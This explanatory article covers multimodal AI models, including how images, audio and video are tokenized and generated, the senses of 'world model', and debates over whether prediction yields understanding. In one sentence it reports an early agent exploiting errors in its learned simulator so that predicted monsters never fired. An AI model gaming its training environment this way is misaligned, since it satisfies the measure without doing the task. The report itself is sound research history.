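# Multimodal AI models and whether they understand the world as people do

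## What has been added to language models, and what "understanding the world" could mean

A multimodal AI model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, images, speech or video. Most well-known multimodal models grew out of language models, which handled only text. Some researchers think that a network trained on video and sound as well as text learns to model the world those recordings show. Others think it mainly learns more about how recordings look and sound.

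A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable settings, that continues a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, such as words or pieces of words, and the network processes them in sequence. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, developers run the network over enormous amounts of text and adjust its settings to make its predictions less wrong. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes produce large errors. The network picks up whatever helps to lower the error, without being given rules of grammar or a map of Europe. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of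 good answers, which turns it into an assistant.

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, which every layer then changes. The pattern of numbers that stands for an input or a concept is called a representation. Representations of related things tend to be close together, so "dog" is nearer to "wolf" than to "invoice". An encoder is a component that turns an image, a sound or a video into lists of numbers that the same network can process. Much of the history of multimodal models consists of finding ways to do this well.

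### Pictures, speech and video

In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a system trained to match images with their captions using 400 million pairs collected from the internet. CLIP could pick the best caption for a photograph from a list, but it could not write one or answer a question about the picture. Chat models gained image input in 2023, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures. GPT-4o, introduced in May 2024, processed sound directly and answered in speech. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode had used three models in sequence, one to transcribe the user's speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. The model writing the reply received only the transcript, without the user's tone of voice, laughter or background noise.

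Video generation developed largely on its own. OpenAI showed its first Sora model in February 2024 and, in September 2025, a successor that added dialogue and sound effects. *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025) described such systems as "critical for training AI models that deeply understand the physical world". OpenAI withdrew the Sora product in April 2026.

A month later Google combined the two tracks in Gemini Omni, a family of models meant to accept any mixture of inputs and eventually to produce any kind of output. The first member, Gemini Omni Flash, takes text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists its training data as audio, video, images and text, with captions at several levels of detail attached to the recordings. A user can film a violinist, ask for a different setting, then for a camera angle over the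 player's shoulder, and each instruction builds on the last result. By November, Nangia (2026) had announced in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* a version that could generate and edit longer clips, 15 seconds at a time.

Google's launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini Omni*, says the model intuitively understands gravity, kinetic energy and fluids, and can reason about what should happen next in a scene. It also promises that the physics will hold up from one edit to the next. The model card, however, lists complex motion, consistency across edits and accurate written text as unsolved difficulties, and Google DeepMind postponed publishing evaluation results until the later release to developers. The announcement is good evidence of what Google was aiming for, but its only evidence that the model has learned any physics is a set of chosen clips, including one of a marble rolling down a chain-reaction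 track.

### What current models take in and produce

Most leading chat models accept fewer modalities than this history might suggest. According to OpenAI's *Models*, an overview for developers, all the company's latest models take text and images and produce text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of one of them, lists audio and video as unsupported and image generation as a tool that the model can call, so the tool makes any picture the model requests. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, has the same inputs and outputs, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory. OpenAI has separate models for speech, such as the one described in its *gpt-audio*, which takes and produces text and audio but no images. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and images as inputs and text as the output for every current Claude model.

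Google's models have usually accepted more kinds of input. *Gemini models* lists text, images, video, audio and PDF documents as inputs for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model of November 2025, and text as its only output. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced one version in November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Google also offers Gemini 4 Live for spoken conversation, which can process video from a camera. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* also lists models for images, music, video and robots.

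| Model | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | text, images | text |
| OpenAI gpt-audio | text, audio | text, audio |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | text, images | text |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | text, images, video, audio, PDF | text |
| Google Gemini 4 Live (December 2026) | text, images, video, audio | text, audio |
| Google Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) | text, images, video, audio | video with audio |

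One brand name can cover several networks. Despite its name, Gemini 4 Live builds mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, which summarizes Google's model card. A test of how well a Gemini 4 model reasons about photographs is therefore weak evidence about the system that answers aloud. Similarly, if a chat product can draw a kitchen, that is no evidence that the model writing the replies could have drawn it.

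### Senses of "world model"

People who think that these systems understand the world often say that they contain, or are, world models. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from World Labs, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, describes "world model" as one of the most overloaded terms in AI. People use it in at least three senses.

The oldest of these ideas comes from psychology. In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. A person about to lift an overfull cup can imagine the movement, foresee the spill and use both hands. For Craik, this is a model because its parts affect one another in the same way as the things they represent, so the person can prepare for events before they happen.

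Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, gave the term a technical meaning. It starts from a loop. An agent, which may be a person, a robot or a program, takes an action. The action changes the state of the world, meaning the complete facts at that moment, down to the position and velocity of every object. The agent never has access to the state itself. It receives observations, such as the pixels of a camera frame, and chooses its next action in the light of them. A world model in this tradition is a predictor of the form

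p(next state | state, action)

which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and what the agent does. For a cup near the edge of a table and a push of a certain strength, it might give a high probability to the cup's sliding a little and a low one to its going over. An agent with such a predictor can compare a gentle push with a hard one before making either. A model trained only to continue videos learns something different, p(next observation | earlier observations). It may learn that cups move when hands are close by, but footage alone makes it harder to separate what the push causes from what merely tends to accompany it.

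David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea to modern neural networks in 2018. In their system, one network compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers. Another predicted the next list from the current one, the player's action and a memory of earlier frames. A very small controller chose the actions. They trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a version of the game Doom entirely inside the network's predictions, and the agent could then play the actual game. In earlier attempts, the agent had exploited errors in the predictions by moving so that the predicted monsters never fired.

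Researchers who examine trained networks use the term differently, to mean a structure they find inside a network that nobody deliberately put there. Suppose a network has learned only to continue written records of chess games. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given fact from a model's representations, to tell where the white queen stands. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not rely on it. To test whether it does, the researcher has to alter the representations as if the queen stood elsewhere and see whether the network's next move changes accordingly.

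Commercial usage blurs these meanings. According to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said when introducing Omni, "With world models, AI is moving from predicting text to simulating reality." He might have meant that Omni predicts the results of actions, that its network contains a model of physics, or only that its videos look real.

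World Labs sorts systems by which part of the loop they output. Renderers output observations, in practice pixels for human eyes, and are judged by how good they look. Text-to-video models are renderers, as is Google's Genie 3 (since followed by Genie 4), which generates a scene frame by frame as the user moves through it. A rendered city can look flawless from a drone but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through its streets. Simulators output state, meaning accurate geometry and objects that obey Newton's laws, in a form that an architect or a robot's control program can use for calculations. Planners take an observation and a goal and output actions. Under this classification, Gemini Omni Flash is a renderer because it outputs video with sound.

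World Labs considers simulators the most consequential of these, and it has a commercial interest in them, since its product Marble generates three-dimensional environments that a physics engine can use. It also claims, more debatably, that rendering, simulating and planning all draw on one underlying understanding. A model that understood how a cup sits on a table, the company argues, should be able to draw the cup from any angle, work out what happens when someone pushes it, and plan how a hand could pick it up. That may be right, but drawing the cup well does not show that a model has this understanding, and the company itself warns that renderers are built to produce plausible-looking output. The division also classifies systems only by their outputs, so it does not address what happens inside them. A renderer has no explicit three-dimensional map of its city, but it might have an implicit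 one in its representations, and finding out requires probes and interventions like those in the chess example.

### Four things that "understands as people do" could mean

The meaning of "understanding" is no more settled. Someone who claims or denies that a model understands the world as people do can mean any of four things. The example of the cup at the edge of the table shows how they differ.

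Understanding the world can mean answering questions about it as a person would. Shown a photograph of the cup and asked what a nudge would do, a model would give the answer a person would, and keep doing so across many cups, tables and nudges. Benchmarks mostly measure this kind of understanding. It is the easiest of the four to test, but also the easiest to satisfy by a shortcut, since "it will fall" is a good guess about a cup near an edge even without seeing the photograph.

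A stronger claim is that a model represents things internally as people do. People see a cup as a solid object with a hidden far side, held up by the table, and they group it with mugs and jugs more readily than with a white lampshade of the same shape. A model could give all the right answers while sorting things by texture or by the words that usually accompany them. Researchers can compare the two by checking whether things that people judge to be alike also have similar representations in the model.

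Models can also be compared with people by the errors they make. People misjudge how far the cup will slide, and they overlook it when their attention is elsewhere. No person would change their answer because the wallpaper was striped, as a model might. Shared errors can be better evidence of shared methods than shared successes are, because any competent method gets the right answer, while wrong answers differ from method to method. Shared errors also matter in practice, because people are used to guarding against the mistakes that other people make.

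Grounding is whatever connects a word or an inner representation to the things it is about. A person connects the word "cup" to cups she has seen, held and dropped, while a language model trained only on text learns the word from other people's sentences. A camera adds a causal link from actual cups to the model's representations. Benchmark scores can't settle whether that is the right kind of link, or whether grounding requires a body that can handle objects, because these are philosophical questions.

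A system can have some of these without the others, and which ones matter depends on how people use it. Reliability means giving correct results consistently, including in cases unlike those the system was tested on. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A cleaning robot told not to break anything needs a fair idea of what breaks and how, and it must also act on that idea.

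### Three views and the points on which they part

On one view, a model that predicts words, sights and sounds well enough must eventually represent the things that produce them, so larger models trained on more modalities will come to model the world. OpenAI based its hopes for Sora on this idea.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of a rival view. He agrees that understanding comes from prediction, but argues that a model should predict abstract states of the world and how actions change them, because most details of a video, such as the exact flicker of leaves in the wind, are unpredictable and unimportant. Such a model is close to the predictor in reinforcement learning.

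Others doubt that adding modalities settles whether a model understands the world. They think a network with a camera and a microphone may still lack what understanding requires, and that a network without them may already have much of it through language. A person can accept either claim without the other.

The views lead to different expectations on four questions that experiments can at least partly answer. The first, about perception, is whether models use the images and sounds they receive or rely largely on expectations learned from text. The second, about physics, is whether video models learn how things move or only how moving things tend to look. The difference shows best in situations unlike their training data. The third, about inner representation, is whether the structures inside these networks resemble the ones people have, and whether the networks rely on them. The fourth,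 about action, is whether a model that draws a scene or steers a robot through it shows an understanding that answering questions does not require, or has only acquired one more skill.

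## How images, sound and video get into and out of a language model

A photograph or recording has to be converted into a sequence of tokens before a language model can use it, and a model that generates images or speech has to convert its numerical output into pixels or sound. These conversions usually lose some information, which the rest of the network can't recover.

### From pixels to tokens

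Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is a convenient example because its developers published the design and the trained networks. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model.

Software first cuts the image into a grid of square patches. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) includes a table that lists the patches as 16 pixels wide in Qwen3-VL and 14 in the earlier Qwen2-VL. A 16-pixel-wide patch starts as 768 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The encoder turns these numbers into a representation of the patch, then revises it using the other patches, so the representation of a brown patch can come to stand for part of a dog's ear. This revision uses attention, the central operation of the transformer, which is the type of network also behind nearly all current language models. Each patch also needs a position.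 Qwen3-VL gives visual tokens horizontal, vertical and time coordinates, whereas words have only an order.

The language model can't use the encoder's output directly, because it learned to work with lists of numbers of a different length and kind. A projection layer converts the output into a form the language model can use. In Qwen3-VL, this is a two-layer network that also compresses each two-by-two block of patches into a single token. The resulting tokens join the words of the user's question in one sequence, and the language model processes them all together. Qwen3-VL also adds information from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. This addition may matter little. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) found that the same technique sped up training of another model without meaningfully improving its benchmark results.

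Some systems use cross-attention instead. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) inserted new layers between those of an already trained language model and supplied the image through them rather than through the token sequence. In these layers, the representation of each word draws on the parts of the image that match it best. Training gradually increased the new layers' influence on the output from zero and left the original language model unchanged. This preserves the model's existing language ability, but visual information enters only at the inserted layers.

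### How an encoder learns to match pictures with words

An encoder helps a language model most if its numbers correspond to things that people put into words. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, described how OpenAI achieved this with CLIP. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a photograph and its caption would end up with similar representations. The measure of similarity, s, is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For image i in a batch of image-caption pairs, the loss is

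L = −log( exp(s_ii / t) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / t) )

Here s_ii is the image's similarity to its own caption, and the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. The temperature t controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The fraction works as the probability the system assigns to the right caption, so the loss is the same −log p used to train language models to predict the next word.

Suppose that a batch has three pairs, and that t is 0.1 to keep the numbers round. The similarities might look like this early in training:

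| Photograph | "a dog" | "a cup" | "a bowl" | Probability of right caption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Cup | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Bowl | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.41 |

For the dog, the calculation is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹) = 148.4 / 158.5 = 0.94. The photograph of the bowl is closer to the caption about the cup than to its own, so it has by far the largest loss. If training raised its similarity to its own caption from 0.3 to 0.5, its loss would fall to 0.35. Without that change, the average loss over the three photographs is 0.61. The same calculation down the columns, which matches each caption to a photograph, gives 0.53. CLIP's loss is the average of the two directions, 0.57.

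Each of CLIP's training batches had 32,768 image-caption pairs, which makes more than a billion wrong pairings. Its temperature started at 0.07. Radford and colleagues had first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognize objects three times more slowly than one that predicted only which words would occur, in any order. Learning became another four times as efficient when they replaced word prediction with matching images to captions.

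This method, called contrastive training, rewards an encoder for capturing whatever distinguishes one caption from another. Captions usually name the main objects but seldom mention details such as which way a cup's handle points, so the training does little to make the encoder preserve them. But an encoder that has never learned from captions is harder to connect to a language model. The developers of STEP3-VL compared a language-trained encoder with DINOv3, which learned from images alone. DINOv3 is excellent at purely visual tasks, but the combined system learned more slowly with it.

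### What a picture or an hour of video costs

Dividing a 1024 × 1024 pixel image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 64 patches along each side, or 4,096 in all. Merging each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token leaves 1,024 tokens, about as many as 750 words of English.

Video takes many more tokens than a still image. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) describes a system that turns a small image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 tokens. At one such frame a second, an hour of video comes to 3,600 × 256 = 921,600 tokens. Qwen3-VL can handle 262,144 tokens at a time, which is enough for about 17 minutes at that rate. To fit in more, developers have to use fewer frames, smaller frames or stronger compression. Flamingo, for example, condensed any number of frames into a short list of fixed length.

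Fine detail is the first thing lost when an image is shrunk to fit a model's token limit. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, allowed at most 1,536 tokens per image, one for each patch of 32 by 32 pixels, and shrank any image that exceeded the limit. A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels would need about 11,700 tokens, so each side has to shrink to just over a third of its length. Lettering 20 pixels high becomes about 7 pixels high, which is barely legible. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the limit fell to 512 tokens, and the same letters would be about 4 pixels high, too small for even a larger language model to read.

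Fast motion can be lost between frames. A cup that slides off a table 75 centimeters high reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so at one frame a second there is only about a 40 percent chance that a frame shows it in the air. Otherwise the model receives a cup on a table followed by pieces on the floor, and has to infer the fall from what it has learned elsewhere. Qwen3-VL puts a written timestamp before each group of frames, which gives the model the time of each group but no information about what happened in between.

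### Sound

The simplest way to give a language model speech is to transcribe it first, as ChatGPT's original voice mode did. A transcript is compact, and any text model can use it, but it usually leaves out tone of voice and background sounds. If two people talk at once, it tends to put one person's words after the other's or lose some of them.

The alternative is to turn the sound itself into tokens. A microphone measures air pressure tens of thousands of times a second, which is too many numbers for a language model to process one by one. A neural codec is a pair of networks, one that compresses sound and one that restores it. The compressing network divides the recording into short slices and represents each slice with entries from a codebook, a numbered list of learned patterns. A single entry is only a rough approximation, so the codec adds a second entry to represent the remaining error,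 a third for the error that is still left, and so on.

The codec in Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, converts 24,000 measurements a second into 12.5 slices a second with eight entries each, or 100 tokens a second. An hour of speech therefore becomes 360,000 tokens. The transcript of the same hour, at 150 words a minute, has 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens. Most of the extra tokens encode how the words sounded and what else was audible. Models that only listen often use a continuous encoder instead of a codebook, as they do for images.

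A live conversation needs sound to flow in both directions. Every 80 milliseconds, Moshi takes in a slice of the user's speech and generates a slice of its own, which is silence when it isn't speaking. It also generates the text of what it is about to say, which helps keep the speech coherent. The codec immediately turns each generated slice into sound, so a reply begins before the model has generated the rest of the sentence. Moshi continues to process the user's speech while it talks, so the user can interrupt it. Simpler systems wait for a detector to signal that the user has finished, and can mistake a pause to think for the end of a turn.

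### Drawing one token at a time

Codebooks also work for pictures, and they let a language model draw the same way it writes. The best-known example is Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). BAAI released it in 2024, and the research appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, according to *对话智源王仲远*, an interview by 董 (2026) with BAAI's head, Wang Zhongyuan.

*Emu3* (2024) describes how a separate network first turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 4,096 tokens, each from a codebook of 32,768 entries. Each token covers 8 by 8 pixels. The original image takes up about 786,000 bytes and the tokens about 7,700, roughly a hundredth as much. A decoder turns the tokens back into an image that looks much like the original, although small faces and lettering are hard to preserve at this rate of compression.

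The developers then trained an ordinary transformer from scratch to predict the next token in text, images and video. A typical training sequence was a caption followed by the picture's tokens, row by row. In some of the data the caption came last, which trained the model to describe pictures as well as draw them. Because a picture has many more tokens than its caption, the developers gave errors on visual tokens half the weight of errors on text tokens.

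Emu3 draws an image as 4,096 tokens, starting at the top left corner. For each token, it predicts which entries are likely, chooses one and adds it to the sequence. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so when the model draws a face, it can make the second eye match the first, but it can't go back and correct the first. When three people judged the images for each of 100 prompts, Emu3 did better than the diffusion model SDXL and about as well as OpenAI's DALL-E 3, both from 2023. This was notable because many researchers had assumed that good image generation required diffusion.

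Emu3 handles video in groups of four frames. At 512 by 512 pixels, each group takes 4,096 tokens, the same as a single image, so the model's limit of 131,072 tokens fits 128 frames, or about five seconds at 24 frames a second. Generation is also slow because the model produces tokens one at a time. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a successor that BAAI trained on more than 10 trillion tokens and then adapted to predict many image tokens in parallel.

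### Diffusion and hybrids

A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. In training, software mixes a clean image with random noise, and the network learns to undo the mixing. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University, used a common version called flow matching. If z₀ is the list of numbers for the clean image, ε a list of random numbers of the same length, and t a value between 0 and 1, the mixture is

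z_t = (1 − t) ε + t z₀

At t = 0 it is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean image. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and outputs v, an estimate of the direction from the noise to the image. The loss is the squared error of this estimate, averaged over many images and noise levels:

L = ‖ v − (z₀ − ε) ‖²

If one number in the list has a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1. The correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2, so an output of 1.0 would give a loss of 0.04. Older diffusion models predict the noise instead, and some recent ones predict the clean image. Given the mixture and t, any one of the direction, the noise and the clean image is enough to calculate the other two.

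To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise, takes a small step in the estimated direction, makes a new estimate and repeats. Tong and colleagues used 25 steps. A single step would produce a blur, because pure noise is compatible with countless pictures and the guess with the smallest squared error is their average. As an outline emerges, fewer pictures remain possible and the estimates become sharper. To make the result follow the caption more closely, the researchers withheld the caption from a tenth of the training examples. The trained network can then make one estimate with the caption and one without, and the software exaggerates the difference.

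Their model is a hybrid in which the same transformer predicts text token by token and generates images by diffusion. Its training loss is the text loss plus three times the diffusion loss. Both this model and Emu3 are unified models, since each interprets and generates images. A looser hybrid connects an already trained language model to an already trained diffusion model, so that the language model's representations guide image generation.

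Researchers disagree about whether one encoder can serve for both understanding and generating images. *AToken* (2026) states the usual position, that generating images requires an encoder that preserves fine visual detail, while understanding them requires one that extracts meaning with the help of text. Tong and colleagues found that SigLIP 2, an encoder trained with text, gave better results than detail-preserving encoders at both answering questions about images and generating them. With it, the score on a test of how well pictures match long descriptions rose from 0.47 to 0.57. It also beat a combination of two specialized encoders. Tong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that encoders like SigLIP 2 reproduce fine detail less faithfully, and a benchmark that checks for the objects in a description won't penalize this flaw much.

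### Video that responds to the user

Video generators like Sora usually remove the noise from all the frames of a clip together, so a user can't intervene partway through. An interactive system has to produce the frames in order. Tong and colleagues trained their model on recordings from robots' cameras. It received four frames and a movement, written as text giving a distance and an angle, and learned to generate the next frame. During training each frame had its own level of noise, so the model learned to restore a noisy frame using clearer ones before it.

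The trained model can run in a loop. The user presses a key to move forward, the software translates this into numbers, and the model generates the new view, which becomes part of the input for the next frame. The model also responded to plain instructions such as "get out of the shadow!", although its training included no commands of that kind. The evidence for this is a few published eight-frame sequences, which don't show how often it fails.

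Speed and memory are the main difficulties. At 24 frames a second, the system has about 42 milliseconds for each frame, so 25 steps of noise removal would leave less than 2 milliseconds for each step. Errors also build up because the model treats its own imperfect frames as a record of the scene. If each frame takes 256 tokens, a limit of 131,072 tokens covers only 21 seconds of play. After that, a room that the user left at the start is no longer in the input, so the model has to invent it again unless the developers have added another form of memory. In the interview with 董, Wang suggests testing the model with a clock. If the camera turns away and comes back ten seconds later, the hands should have moved by ten seconds.

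### Attached encoders and native multimodality

Qwen3-VL combines a vision encoder and a language model that had been trained separately. Its developers first trained only the network connecting them, on 67 billion tokens, and left the other two parts unchanged. They then trained all three together on about 2.1 trillion tokens of text, images and video. Critics of this approach think visual training starts too late. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) argues that the approach forces visual information into a space that language has already shaped, and so restricts what the model can do with it.

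In native multimodality, developers train one network on several modalities from the start. The survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the strictest version, in which every part of the system learns from the first step and a single loss covers all modalities. Training this way is unstable without special precautions, and the proportions of text and images in each batch directly affect what the network learns.

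Many models with the label "native" are less pure than this. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a model that learned from text and images from the first step, but with a ready-made encoder from Qwen3-VL. Of its 15.2 trillion training tokens, only 10 to 15 percent were multimodal. Qwen3.5 also counts as native in *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026), which nevertheless describes an encoder and patch merger much like those of its predecessor. When images enter training and whether the model has a separate encoder are two different choices:

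| Model | When images enter training | What converts the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | after language training | separately trained encoder, later adjusted |
| Youtu-VL 2.0 | from the first step | encoder taken from Qwen3-VL |
| Tong and colleagues | from the first step | separately trained encoder, kept fixed |
| Emu3 | from the first step | separately trained codebook |
| Wu and colleagues | from the first step | a single layer, trained with the rest |

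The largest comparison of models with and without a separate encoder is *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers at Apple and Sorbonne University trained 457 models from scratch. For the same amount of computation, the two designs reached almost the same loss. Models without an encoder did slightly better at small sizes, needed fewer parameters (adjustable settings) and trained faster. After further training on questions about images, they scored 47.6 on average, against 46.8 for those with an encoder. But these were small models working on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Without an encoder to condense the image, processing high resolution takes a lot of computation, which is a serious drawback for reading documents.

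Two studies together favor introducing images early in training, at least for large models. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) compared early and late introduction with the total amount of data held constant. Early introduction protected the model's command of text, while late introduction made it better at predicting captions. The benefit of late introduction to captions shrank with the square root of model size, halving when the model became four times as large, but the harm to text stayed the same. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* reports the best visual understanding when images are present from the first update. The two results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Liew and colleagues also found that the lower loss on captions did not lead to better scores on visual benchmarks.

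Developers have also worried that images would take up capacity that a model needs for language. Wu and colleagues estimate how much more computation a native model needs to predict text as well as a text-only one. The increase was 4.7 percent with one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, and 16.9 percent with three for every ten. Tong and colleagues found that adding video did not worsen prediction of familiar kinds of text. Adding captioned images worsened it somewhat, which they attribute to the unusual style of captions rather than to the pictures.

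They found the amount of data a harder problem to solve. As models grow, the ideal amount of visual data grows faster than that of text. They estimate that going from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters raises the need for visual data 51-fold relative to text, though this extrapolates far beyond any model they trained. The gap is smaller in a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token and can therefore reserve some for vision.

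All of these comparisons used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. At those sizes, native training affects a model's cost and its balance between text and vision, but nobody has shown that it produces a fundamentally different understanding of images.

### What developers of closed models do not disclose

For the leading commercial models, outsiders usually can't tell which of these methods the developer used. Google says it built Gemini to be natively multimodal "from the ground up". The model card for its video model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), describes the architecture in one sentence, as a transformer with native support for all its kinds of input. It doesn't give the parameter count, the amount of training data or the frame rate for input video. It also doesn't mention an encoder or a codec, or say whether the model generates video by diffusion, token-by-token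 prediction or a hybrid. The card says Omni "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models", which could describe one network or several working together.

OpenAI and Anthropic likewise never published the designs of GPT-4V and Claude 3, their first chat models to accept images. If a closed model misses a brief event in a video, a user therefore cannot tell whether it misinterpreted the relevant frame or never received it.

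## The view that predicting words, sights and sounds builds a model of the world

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, explained the argument from prediction with a detective novel in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. On the novel's last page, the detective is about to name the murderer, and the next word is the name. Someone who had absorbed only the style of such novels could tell that a name was coming, but giving a high probability to the right name requires a grasp of the clues, alibis and motives. Sutskever argued that text is a kind of projection of the world, because people write about the world, and that a network that predicts text well enough therefore learns about the world behind it.

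Extended to sights and sounds, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To predict varied data well, a model has to capture whatever produced the data.
2. The physical world produces the sights and sounds that cameras and microphones record.
3. So a model that predicts text, images, sound and video well enough has to capture the physical world, which means that it contains a model of it.

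The first premise assumes that shortcuts eventually stop working. In a film of a kitchen, most frames are nearly identical to the one before, so a network can predict well by copying. Copying fails when the camera turns away from a table with a cup on it and then turns back. A network that keeps some record of the cup will predict the returning view better than one that doesn't. Adding modalities makes more shortcuts fail. If the microphone picks up a crash while the camera points at the window, a network can better predict the next view of the table by connecting the sound with a broken cup. Supporters expect such connections to accumulate until they amount to a model of the kitchen.

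It is less clear how much the extra modalities add. Some vision researchers think language models already hold a good model of the visible world, because people have described so much of it. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma, Antonio Torralba and colleagues at MIT asked language models to write short programs that draw objects and scenes. Many of the drawings were recognizable, and an image network trained only on such drawings could tell apart some of the contents of real photographs. The drawings were weak on texture, exact shape and the places where objects touch, details that are common in photographs but that people rarely put into words.

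### Sora and video as simulation

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on the first Sora, makes the best-known case for applying the argument to video. OpenAI trained a diffusion model on videos and images of many lengths and shapes, without building in any knowledge of objects or three-dimensional space. As training went on, the model's videos improved markedly. Scenery moved consistently as the camera turned, and people and animals often persisted while something hid them from view. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man who ate a burger left bite marks. OpenAI attributed these abilities purely to scale and called further scaling "a promising path" toward simulators of the physical and digital world.

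The report also listed failures. Glass did not shatter correctly, food did not always change when someone ate it, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. The report gave example clips but no success rates, so readers can't tell how often the model got details such as the burger's bite marks right.

One of the report's successes complicates the second premise. Sora could generate convincing scenes from the video game Minecraft, where a tree stays in the air after a player removes the bottom of its trunk. Game engines, animators and film editors produce much of the world's video, and the physical world only indirectly determines what that video shows. To predict all this footage well, a model has to represent several sets of rules and work out from the first frames which applies. People do the same when they switch from a cartoon to the news, so the complication doesn't refute the premise.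 But it does mean that a network can predict its training data well and still generate a floating tree in a scene that should follow real physics.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, drew a conclusion like OpenAI's from Veo 3, Google's 2025 video generator. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that July, he said he was surprised by how it handled liquids and materials, because he had worked in games early in his career and knew how hard such effects are to program by hand. He had expected that a system would need to act in the world to learn intuitive physics, but Veo seemed to have learned some by watching video. By "understanding" he meant that the model could predict coherent next frames. His claim is easy to accept under this modest definition, but the definition leaves open whether the model's predictions would still be right in situations unlike those in its training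 videos.

OpenAI's commitment to video has wavered. In 2025 it compared the first Sora to GPT-1, the earliest of its GPT language models, implying that much progress was still to come. In March 2026 it announced that it would close Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the product was using a lot of scarce computing power, and the research team would continue working on world simulation for robotics. The app closed in April, and developers were to keep access until 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. In November, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers to other teams as its general-purpose models began to run robots. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported a plan to bring the video model back. A shortage of computing power is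 a business reason, so the closure is poor evidence against the argument that prediction builds a model of the world.

### Visual puzzles for a video generator

If prediction builds a general model of the visible world, a video generator should be able to do things nobody trained it to do. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). "Zero-shot" means that the model received no examples of the task and no extra training for it. The researchers gave Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and the model continued the picture as an eight-second video. To find the edges in a photograph, for example, they asked for a video in which the edges turn into black outlines and everything else fades away.

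The researchers generated 18,384 videos. They tried 62 tasks informally, with 12 videos for each, and judged for themselves which videos solved the task. The tasks included removing objects from a pile in an order that wouldn't topple it, showing which things fit into a backpack, and simulating how air resistance affects a fall. The researchers counted even one success in 12 as a sign that the model had the ability, which is a generous standard.

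Wiedemer and colleagues measured seven further tasks more carefully, usually reporting the best of ten attempts. When asked to line up the animals in a picture, Veo 3 produced the right number up to 93 percent of the time, while its predecessor, Veo 2, did about as well as chance. Veo 3 solved 78 percent of mazes on a five-by-five grid, where a red circle had to slide to a green one without crossing a wall, and Veo 2 solved 14 percent. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at finding edges, compared with 0.90 for a specialized system. Google released the two Veo models within about half a year of each other, and much of the researchers' optimism is based on this rate of improvement.

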